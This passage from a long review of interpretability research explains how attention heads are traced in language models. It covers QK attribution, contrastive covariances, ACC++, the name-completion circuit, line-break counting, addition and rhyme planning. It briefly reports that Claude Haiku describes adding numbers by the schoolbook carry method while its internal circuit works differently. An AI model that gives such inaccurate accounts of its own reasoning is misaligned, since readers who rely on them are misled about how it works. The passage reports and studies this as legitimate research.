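The number in brackets is a weight for one pair of features. It depends on the head and on the two directions, so a researcher could compute it without running the model on any text. The strengths then determine how much the pair matters on a given prompt. (If the model rescales the stream before its heads read it, the directions have to go through the same rescaling first.)

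Suppose a head attends from the end of a multiple-choice question to one of the options. The features and numbers in this table are invented. The pair weights are already divided by √d, and b and e are zero.

| Query feature (strength) | Key feature (strength) | Pair weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "answer due" (2) | "correct answer" (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "answer due" (2) | "number" (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
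| "English" (1) | "correct answer" (3) | 0 | 0 |
| "English" (1) | "number" (1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The score is 3.4, and 3.0 of it comes from the pairing of "answer due" on the query side with "correct answer" on the key side. Removing "correct answer" lowers the score to 0.4. Removing "answer due" instead lowers it to 0.2, although "correct answer" is still there at full strength. The two reductions, 3.0 and 3.2, add up to more than the whole score because each removal eliminates the same pair. The pair's 3.0 therefore can't meaningfully be divided between the two features.

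Real lists are much longer. With 50 active features at each position there would be 2,500 pairs, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest first. If b on the query side forms a large term with some key feature, the head tends to attend to positions with that feature whatever the current token is. Terms with e are the part of the score that comes from activity the autoencoder missed.

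### From one head to the whole graph

A list of pairs explains why one head attended to one position. To find out whether that mattered for the output, researchers have to connect the head to the edges of the graph, which is difficult in a deep model because there are so many possible routes. In a hypothetical model with ten heads per layer, information can pass through one of the ten heads or stay in the residual stream, so there are 11 options at every layer. That makes 11³, or 1,331, routes between two features three layers apart, and about 26 billion across ten layers.

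Kamath and colleagues avoid this by recording features at every layer. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of each layer and draw edges only between features in adjacent layers. Any influence that crosses several layers then has to pass through a feature or an error node at each one, so no single edge can combine the effects of a chain of heads. The team also tried training autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers, and replacing those layers with a kind of transcoder that moves information between positions. With both of these, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. In the method they chose, however, the edges that run through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

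Several heads in the same layer can still carry one edge. The head loading measures each head's share. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, the loading of head h is

A_h · z_s · z_t · (v_s W_V W_O v_tᵀ)

A_h is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's position, z_s and z_t are the strengths of the two features, and v_s and v_t are their directions. The bracket contains the head's OV circuit and measures how far the copied source feature points in the target's direction. All the heads' loadings add up to the part of the edge that runs through attention. Any remainder runs through the MLP or stays in the stream.

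Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the source feature has strength 2 and the target feature has strength 3. One head puts a weight of 0.8 on the source and has a match of 0.5 in the bracket, so its loading is 0.8 × 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 2.4. Another head has a better match, 1.0, but a weight of only 0.1, so its loading is 0.6. The first head accounts for 80 per cent of the edge, so a researcher would look at its QK attributions first.

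Jermyn and colleagues found evidence in an 18-layer transformer against assigning each edge to a single head. They trained auxiliary networks to imitate an attention layer, using features that move between positions through a mixture of heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the networks usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and the features were harder to interpret. Models seem to spread some of their attention behaviour across heads, much as superposition spreads features across neurons.

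### Aunt Sally and the French antonym

To explain why the model predicted "Sally", Kamath and colleagues traced the edges into the "Sally" score and the "say Sally" features at the second "Aunt". A small set of heads carried these edges. The heads' attention scores came from two kinds of match, one that favoured any name and another that favoured the names of aunts and uncles.

The team tested this by picking heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and scaling down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the input to these heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits could still copy "Sally", so any change in the output had to come from attention. The model then predicted generic names for an aunt instead of "Sally". This is quite good evidence for the mechanism, although the test required changing a surprisingly large number of heads. The team suspects that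 later heads start attending when the chosen ones stop. When the team froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

Researchers usually call the earlier of the two heads in induction a previous-token head, a name that suggests it attends by position alone. In this prompt, its score came mostly from a match between "first name" features at "Sally" and features for a title before a name, which are active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Position probably matters as well, because these features would not determine which title the head attends to if the text contained several.

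A longer version of the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with a second "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". "Mary" features in the query matched features for a token after "Mary", as in the standard account of induction. Separately, features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, were not strong, so two independent matches led the heads to attend to "Sue". The repeated random tokens that researchers use to identify induction heads would have revealed only the first.

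The antonym prompt was *Le contraire de "petit" est* ("the opposite of 'small' is"), which the model continues with "grand" ("large"). The original attribution graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", and the researchers had guessed that certain heads reverse the meaning of what they copy. At the time, they could not confirm this or explain what would trigger such heads. Head loadings showed that a limited group of heads carried these edges, and QK attribution pointed to "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key.

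When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features in the key had a similar but weaker effect. The wrong answers are the most convincing part of this result, because a model that has lost the instruction to reverse a meaning should still produce words related to smallness. But QK attribution explains only when the heads act. The change from "small" to "large" happens in their OV circuits, which this experiment did not analyze.

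### The multiple-choice question

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The old graph showed an edge from "B" to the answer "B". The new analysis found a fairly small set of heads whose attention scores came from "correct answer" features at the tokens of option B. These features matched query features that indicate a multiple-choice answer is due, and they also formed large terms with the constant on the query side. The heads therefore seem to favor attending to correct answers all the time, and more strongly when the model has to pick one.

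In one intervention, the team suppressed the "correct answer" features in the keys for option B. In two others, they also added these features to the keys for option A or option C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism.

This account doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War 2" at the question's tokens, but error nodes hid how the information got from one place to the other. So the team can explain how the model finds an option it has already marked as correct, but knows much less about how it marks that option.

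An online essay, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, argues that such features cannot be the main mechanism in general. If the options come before the question, the tokens of "1945" cannot hold information about whether 1945 is correct, because no head can draw on later tokens. This logic is sound, and the essay adds that nearly the same heads are responsible for the answer in both orders, which would be odd if the model used a different mechanism for each. But the experiments covered only Llama 3 models and only the heads that affect the output directly, and the same heads could respond to different features in the two orders.

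### Pairs that lower a score

Some pair weights are negative, which means that the two features together make a head attend less. Kamath and colleagues found both positive and negative weights when Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they clashed. The pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raised the score in the first group and lowered it in the second, while the pair of "red" and "banana" features did the opposite. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

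In the prompt about a yellow banana, the team then suppressed a "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads and added a "red" one. The first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head from either group could also flip an answer.

The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". In one group of heads, features at "23" for numbers that go up in fives matched "5" and clashed with "6". As with the banana, there was no clear sign that the model calculated the sum before comparing it with 23. Checking an answer may therefore be a different process from producing one, although this evidence covers only two types of question.

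Negative pairs can also explain mistakes. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave 129 two-option questions to Haiku, which answered them all correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93 per cent of cases, but the heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong option.

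QK attribution showed that the usual positive pair was still present, but a strongly negative pair now counteracted it. The negative pair combined a query feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" with key features for harmful phrases. In one head, its weight was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. The "refuse and redirect" feature had a negligible interaction with the "correct answer" feature itself. Suppressing "refuse and redirect" only in the queries of some middle-layer heads was enough to restore accuracy to 93 per cent.

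Suppressing the "harm detection" feature on the correct option did not consistently work equally well, though it should have if the explanation were complete, since it removes the other half of the negative pair. Adding the feature to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but only with changes at more layers. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its detection of harm over several features and layers, and they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

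### What the list of pairs leaves out

QK attribution explains a head's raw scores, but the head's output depends on the weights after the softmax. In the invented example, suppose the two wrong options have only the "number" feature. They score 0.4 each and the correct option scores 3.4, so the head gives each wrong option a weight of about 0.05 and the correct one about 0.91. Now suppose another feature raises both wrong options to 3.4. Each option then gets a weight of one third, although every pair in the table is unchanged. A researcher who looked only at the correct option could not tell why its weight had fallen.

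The method gives the pairs at every position, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important competitors and look for them by hand.

Token position also makes attention harder to explain. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The pair weight then changes with the distance between the two tokens, and no feature in the stream accounts for the change. Kamath and colleagues say that the basic approach extends to such models, but they leave positional effects out of their three main cases.

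Another problem is the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which blocked the search for the origin of the "correct answer" features. Goel and colleagues found that it also interacts with "refuse and redirect" in ways they could not characterise. A better autoencoder should reduce this problem, and two methods from 2026 avoid it by not using autoencoders.

### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a property that they suspect a head of matching. They collect queries together with two sets of keys, one in which the property matches the query and one in which it does not, while other properties stay the same as far as possible. For each set they compute the average product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate, and then they take the difference:

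ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | no match]

In an invented example, the query for fruit is (2, 1), the key of "apple" is (3, 1) and the key of "truck" is (1, 1). Multiplying each query coordinate by each key coordinate gives 6, 2, 3 and 1 for "apple" and 2, 2, 1 and 1 for "truck", so the differences are 4, 0, 2 and 0. The subtraction helps because it cancels the second key coordinate, which is the same for both words. The head must therefore use the first key coordinate to distinguish fruit from other things.

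For real vectors, which have about a hundred coordinates, Lee and colleagues use singular value decomposition, a standard technique that splits a matrix into pairs of directions and ranks the pairs by strength. Here, each pair has one direction for queries and one for keys. The number of strong pairs shows how many dimensions the head uses for the property.

This method has passed a test with a known answer, which QK attribution in Haiku has not. Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads on an artificial task in which the head had to match two hidden variables, each with a known number of dimensions. The method recovered those numbers as long as the head had enough dimensions for both variables. Swapping the recovered parts of two keys moved all the attention from one position to the other. When the head had too few dimensions, it used superposition, and the method no longer recovered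 the right numbers. Nobody knows how often this happens in real models.

The team then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads in these models act as filters. Given a mixed list and a category such as fruit, they attend to the items in that category. Each of five categories took up a single dimension. This may be unsurprising, because if the queries for one category are nearly identical, the difference can hardly have more than one strong dimension. Swapping the five-dimensional part of the keys between an item of the requested category and another item moved much of the attention, far more than swapping five random dimensions did. But some attention did not move, so these heads must also use other features.

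The other test used prompts that put nine objects in labelled boxes and asked, for example, which box the jam was in. A model can find the answer by the object's identity or by its place in the order, and earlier research had found that models use both. Lee and colleagues located these two kinds of information in separate parts of the same heads. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Changing either part shifted some of the attention, and changing both shifted most of it.

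They could also split each raw score into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. In one example, identity contributed more than order, and some of the score belonged to neither. The head also gave one wrong box a high score for order and another a high score for identity, errors that are easy to miss in the final attention pattern. None of this required training an auxiliary network, but the researchers had to know which properties to look for, so they would not have found a "refuse and redirect" feature unless someone had already thought of it.

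### ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ACC++. It needs the model's weights, a threshold and one run of the model on one prompt, but no autoencoders or list of properties. For a head that attends from one token to another, it works as follows.

1. It splits the residual stream at each of the two positions into the contributions of earlier components.
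2. It applies singular value decomposition to the head's QK matrix, which gives pairs of directions that the head can match.
3. It treats each component's output along each direction as a candidate signal and estimates how much that signal contributes to the attention weight.
4. It removes the most important signals one by one, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below the threshold.

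The signals that the method had to remove explain why the head attends where it does. The method then repeats the steps on the heads that produced those signals, working back through the model until it has a circuit for the prompt.

ACC++ recalculates the softmax after every removal, so it accounts for competition between positions. The earlier version, in Franco and Crovella's *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, used a linear substitute, the score of one token minus the average score of the others, which brought in many unnecessary components. On sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the next word should be "Mary", ACC++ reduced the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B from 688 nodes to 87, and from 7,086 connections to 215. The reduction in Pythia-160M was smaller, from 123 nodes to 76. ACC++ also handles rotary embeddings by rotating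 the stream vectors before analysing them.

Like an autoencoder's features, these signals come without labels, so Franco and colleagues had a language model write them. They used another prompt to test whether each label fitted the texts where the signal was strongest more often than it fitted random texts. By this measure, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. This is a weak test, and the share was lowest in the largest of the three models.

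In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the person who receives the object is named first or second in the sentence. One head in layer 9 moved the correct name to the output in both groups, but it received very different signals. When the recipient came second, as in a sentence about Jack and Kelly where Jack gives Kelly a basketball, the head matched a feature that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, the head relied on vaguer cues about repeated structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording than with the order of the names.

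This finding weakens the objection to "correct answer" features. The objection assumed that a model that uses the same heads probably uses the same mechanism, but a head can do one job with different inputs. Franco and colleagues saw something similar across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language, and closely related languages had more similar circuits. Differences between circuits correlated with two measures of linguistic distance, at 0.83 and 0.88, but each correlation is based on only six pairs of languages.

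| | Needs | Explains | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | A trained sparse autoencoder for each layer | The raw score, as pairs of features | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Contrastive covariances | A property chosen beforehand and many contrasting examples | The raw score, as chosen properties plus a remainder | Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 3-4B |
| ACC++ | One run, the weights and a threshold | The attention weight, as signals from earlier components | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, Gemma-2 2B, mGPT |

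Contrastive covariances suit a researcher who already has a hypothesis, while ACC++ and QK attribution can reveal features that nobody expected. ACC++ needs much less setup for a new model than QK attribution, but its signals get labels only at the end, and many never get a convincing one. Since the experiments used different models and tasks, they do not show whether the three methods would explain the same head in the same way.

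ACC++ also stops when it reaches an MLP. If an MLP wrote the decisive signal, the circuit shows this but not what caused the MLP to write it. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents a method that continues through MLPs and also needs only one run. On the same kind of sentence, it gave the recipient's name the most credit in 97 per cent of prompts in GPT-2 Small. However, it divides the credit among components and tokens without identifying the features they exchange. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has instead trained interpretable units for both attention and MLPs. Anyone can use Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* to generate graphs with both kinds of unit for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

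## Has any capability been explained from input to output?

To explain a capability, researchers have to combine findings about single attention heads and features into an account that runs from the input tokens to the output. They can then apply the four tests of faithfulness, completeness, new inputs and prediction to that account. They have come closest on tasks with one-token answers.

### Completing a name in GPT-2 Small

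For several years, the standard example was a circuit that Wang and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The circuit produces this answer in three steps, which roughly amount to looking for the name that occurs only once.

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name is a repeat. Duplicate-token heads attend straight to the first "John". Other heads find it through induction.
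2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") carry this information to the last token, where it makes the next group of heads attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads. To test its faithfulness, Wang and colleagues measured how much higher the model scored the correct name than the wrong one. The average gap was 3.56 in the whole model. When they replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages from similar sentences, the gap changed by only 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the performance. But they left every MLP running, so this result shows that the task needs few heads but doesn't measure how much of the MLPs' work the circuit explains.

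Completeness was harder to achieve. Removing all the name-mover heads reduced the gap by only about 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues added these backup heads to the circuit, but an automated search still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently.

The circuit did better at prediction. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, it should make mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something to someone. GPT-2 then rated the wrong name as more likely about 23 per cent of the time, which it almost never did without the added sentence.

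One part of the mechanism stayed unexplained. The S-inhibition heads passed on information about where the first "John" was, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether this was its place in the text, its distance from the second "John" or something else. Researchers who later trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2's attention layers found features that suggested the model simply records whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and".

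They checked this without using the autoencoders. At the second "John", they replaced the output of two attention layers with output from a very different sentence, which had new names and extra text at the start and in the middle. About 93 per cent of the effect on the score gap remained as long as the repeated name was on the same side of "and". When they changed only "and" to "alongside" in the original sentence, about 43 per cent remained.

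The finding also corrected the description of the S-inhibition heads. When the repeated name follows "and", as John does in "Mary and John", these heads make the name movers avoid the name after "and", as Wang and colleagues had thought. When the repeated name comes first, as in "John and Mary", the same heads make the name movers attend more to the name after "and", so "inhibition" describes only half of what they do. Franco and colleagues' two groups of circuits, which also depended on the order of the names, are consistent with this correction.

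Even so, the autoencoders could not replace the older account with a complete one based on features, because they distorted the model's activity too much in the first layer and in several later layers, including those with the S-inhibition and name-mover heads. The account of the best-studied circuit in a small model is fairly faithful at the level of heads, but nobody could trace the circuit's features from input to output.

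### Line breaking in Claude Haiku 3.5

The most detailed account of a capability in a commercial model concerns a more ordinary task, predicting line breaks. Emails, old source code and scanned documents often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model must predict a line break when the next word won't fit, although it receives only tokens, which carry no label for their length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Haiku does this.

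Researchers removed the line breaks from prose texts and rewrapped them at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which takes up 42. The model predicts "aluminum." as the next word, which needs ten more characters including the space, so it breaks the line. When the atomic number is 50 instead, the model writes "tin" on the same line because it fits.

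#### Counting characters

Haiku's embeddings contain the approximate length of each token. In the first layer, five attention heads use these lengths to estimate the current position in the line. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens.

Suppose, for illustration, that one head attends to the line break for the first ten tokens of a line. Over those tokens, it adds evidence for a count of about 40 characters, because the average token has about four. Once its attention moves away from the break, it adds evidence for a higher count. In both cases, its OV circuit corrects the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at other points, so together they give a finer estimate than any one head could.

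Gurnee and colleagues used R² to measure how well the heads predict the true count. R² is the share of the variation in the count that the prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect. The five heads in the first layer reached 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reached 0.97. They left out the MLPs because they had found that attention affected the count four times as much.

#### A curve instead of a number line

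When the team averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve in about six dimensions. (Smooth curves and surfaces are called manifolds, hence the paper's title.) Ten features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. One is active at counts of about 35 to 55 and another at about 45 to 65, and the stretches get wider as the count rises. A probe that treats the count as a position on a straight line still works very well, with an R² of 0.985 after the second layer, even though Haiku does not store the count that way.

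A curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones apart. On a straight line, 150 counts would either have to sit very close together or stretch to enormous values, and giving each count its own dimension would use up far too much of the stream. But the curve has to ripple, so a count also faintly resembles some counts much further along. A simulation reproduced these ripples by packing 100 points into six dimensions, with each point attracted to its neighbours and repelled by the rest.

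The curve also lets Haiku compare two counts. At each line break, Haiku uses a similar curve to store the width of the line that has just ended. Certain heads, which the team calls boundary heads, detect when the current count is approaching this width. If both counts were stored as plain numbers, a head could only multiply them, and the product would rise steadily along the line without marking the limit.

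When positions lie on a curve, a head's QK circuit can rotate one set of them relative to the other. As a simplification, imagine that counts lie on a circle, with 6 degrees per character. A width of 50 is then at 300 degrees. A head could turn every count forward by 48 degrees, or eight characters, and then compare it with the width.

| Characters so far | Angle after turning | Difference from width | Match (cosine) |
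|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 168° | 132° | −0.67 |
| 35 | 258° | 42° | 0.74 |
| 42 | 300° | 0° | 1.00 |
| 49 | 342° | 42° | 0.74 |

The match is best when eight characters remain. For lines of 60 characters, the same rotation gives the best match at 52, so the head works for any width. (A plain circle would confuse a count of 5 with one of 65, which is one reason to use more dimensions.)

The real heads behave much like this. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths never match better than about 0.25. After a boundary head's QK circuit transforms them, the match is almost 1 for widths slightly greater than the count. The head therefore attends to the last line break when the line is nearly full. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but Haiku has several with different rotations, and their combined output covers the whole range.

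#### Does the next word fit?

The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so adding them gives each combination a different result. A flat boundary can then separate the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

Gurnee and colleagues applied this boundary to real text. Given one position where a line break was due and one where it was not, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some errors come from cases where Haiku predicts a different next word from the one in the text. In the attribution graph for the aluminium example, the most influential feature predicts a line break when the next word would not fit on the line. Its two largest inputs are a "say aluminum" feature and a feature for the approaching end of the line.

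#### How well the account holds up

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's six dimensions from one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. The researchers also replaced the activity for a count of 42 with the average activity for other counts, which changed whether Haiku broke the line. Both experiments also worked for the number of remaining characters.

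One test used what the team calls visual illusions. Some of the heads that measure lines normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In lists of changes to source code, they also attend to the symbol "@@", which comes before the line being counted. If the account is right, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disturb the count even when the line stays the same length. When the team tried this, the heads attended partly to "@@", and Haiku no longer predicted the line break as before.

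For comparison, the team inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Most of them moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, but a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly code symbols, and they tended to divert the attention of the same heads. This is good evidence, because someone who knew only that Haiku can wrap text would have no reason to expect "@@" to matter more than another pair.

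The account holds up well under interventions and on new widths, but it is incomplete. It does not explain how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or what it does when the next word consists of several tokens. It identifies features for the answer "aluminium", but not how Haiku retrieves the fact that element 13 is aluminium. Because the main experiments change one quantity at a time, they give no figure directly comparable to the 87 per cent for GPT-2. The account also covers only one job of heads that may have several, like the polysemantic line-break head that Luger and colleagues studied.

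Getting even this far took a lot of work. The team first made little progress with probes and patching alone, because they did not know that the model kept separate counts for position and width, or that it stored the width only at line breaks. They used the features in the attribution graph to work out where to look. To build the geometric account, they then had to guess which quantities lay on curves and measure each one, and nobody has a general method for this.

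#### Attempts to find it in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same count in several families of downloadable models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained a linear probe on every layer.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe (R²) | Layer of best probe |
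|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (four sizes) | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

Most of the stronger models had a smooth curve ordered by position, but three dimensions captured nearly all of it, and the signal was never strongest in the first two layers. Size alone did not determine which models could predict line breaks. The largest GPT-2 predicted fewer than 20 per cent of them, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64 per cent. T-Tech suspects that the difference came from the training data.

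Probes for the count worked about equally well on the two Pythia models, but the larger model predicted far more of the breaks. So a model can contain the count and still be bad at the task, presumably because a later step fails, such as comparing the count with the width or predicting the next word.

The researchers only observed the models. They did not change the count to see what would happen, and they did not look for boundary heads. Every line had the same maximum width, so the experiments also can't show whether open models compare the count with a width that varies. The results support the claim that models represent counts on a curve, but the rest of the mechanism has been tested only in Haiku.

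### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies a range of capabilities in Haiku using the older type of attribution graph, which keeps attention frozen.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, rather than working from right to left and carrying a digit. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features for adding roughly 36 to roughly 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Its feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

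The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, and it is also active in texts that contain no sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering counts from 1959, so Haiku has to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. The account of the last digit therefore also holds for a quite different kind of text, although it does not explain how Haiku recognises that the citation calls for addition.

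Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its reply was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in schools. The graph for this prompt contained the same two paths as before and no sign of that method. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, through training that shaped its internal method without any text describing it. This is a single example, but a clear one, and it means that a researcher cannot find out how a model does arithmetic by asking it.

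### Planning a rhyme

Haiku appears to have planned a rhyme in advance when Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph for "rabbit", features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku, which writes one token at a time, to choose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

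These features also affected the words that led up to the rhyme. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for making a comparison. Suppressing them changed the middle of the line to words that suited "habit". When the researchers suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", the last word changed only if they did this at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a broader test by adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases and usually adapted the rest of the line to fit. So the model can write towards a word it has already represented. It is less certain how often it does this without the added features, because the team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the features may not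 capture all of its plans.

The evidence for addition and rhyming is weaker than for line breaking on two of the four tests. Because the graphs replace Haiku's MLPs with transcoders, a path in the graph may not exist in Haiku itself. Some of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions also comes from the method, which holds the altered layers at fixed values and so prevents unexpected effects there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in Haiku's actual output as their best evidence. These changes support the predicted effects of the interventions, but they do not show that the described steps are faithful or complete.

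The examples are also more favourable than a typical result. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases from that quarter. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Unspoken steps in larger models

Haiku also answers questions that take two steps. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". (The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step method is not the only one at work.)

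In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic extended such experiments to newer and larger models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They did not train a set of features. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, asks which words a model's internal state makes it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they computed the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The fraction measures how a tiny change in the stream at position t changes the final stream at the same or a later position t′. The E is an average over all such positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying a stream vector by the averaged matrix and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text, so the scores indicate which words the vector tends to lead to in general.

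The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped only the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the stream, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

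The researchers tested whether the direction for "spider" might already contain some "8", in which case exchanging it would change the answer directly. They compared exchanging the intermediate word, "spider", with exchanging the answer itself. Exchanging the intermediate word took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, as one would expect if the model uses that word to work out the answer.

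The lens also showed longer chains. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and at the last token the lens ranked 21 first, then 42, then 49, in successively later layers. Sonnet 4.5 ended a couplet with "the coming fight", and replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". This result, from a different method and model, supports the earlier finding about planned rhymes.

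The researchers compare these word-like directions to a global workspace, which in neuroscientific theory is a small amount of shared information that many separate processes can read. If the comparison holds, swapping one direction for another should change the answers to many different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent in the model's answers. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps gave the expected answer, or 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, either because the model often uses numbers in some other form or because the lens finds their directions less accurately.

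When a Claude model continued a wrapped text, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not affect where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked it how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model had the count in both cases, but it used different representations to wrap the text and to report the length. Haiku may misdescribe how it adds for a similar reason, though nobody has tested this.

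Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, explains the main limitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He says that the lens finds a model's variables but not the algorithm that computes them. It shows that Opus 4.5 reaches 21 and then 42, but not how it adds 4 to 17 or doubles the result. The account of 36 plus 59 covers a shorter calculation but explains more of it.

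Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in this way, and he reports replicating the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But on some of the prompts he examined in that model, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate word, so the two-step explanation may not hold for every question. The lens is easy to try. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, used it on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B and found "spiders" in the middle layers, but did not intervene to test whether the model used the word.

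### How long is the longest explained task?

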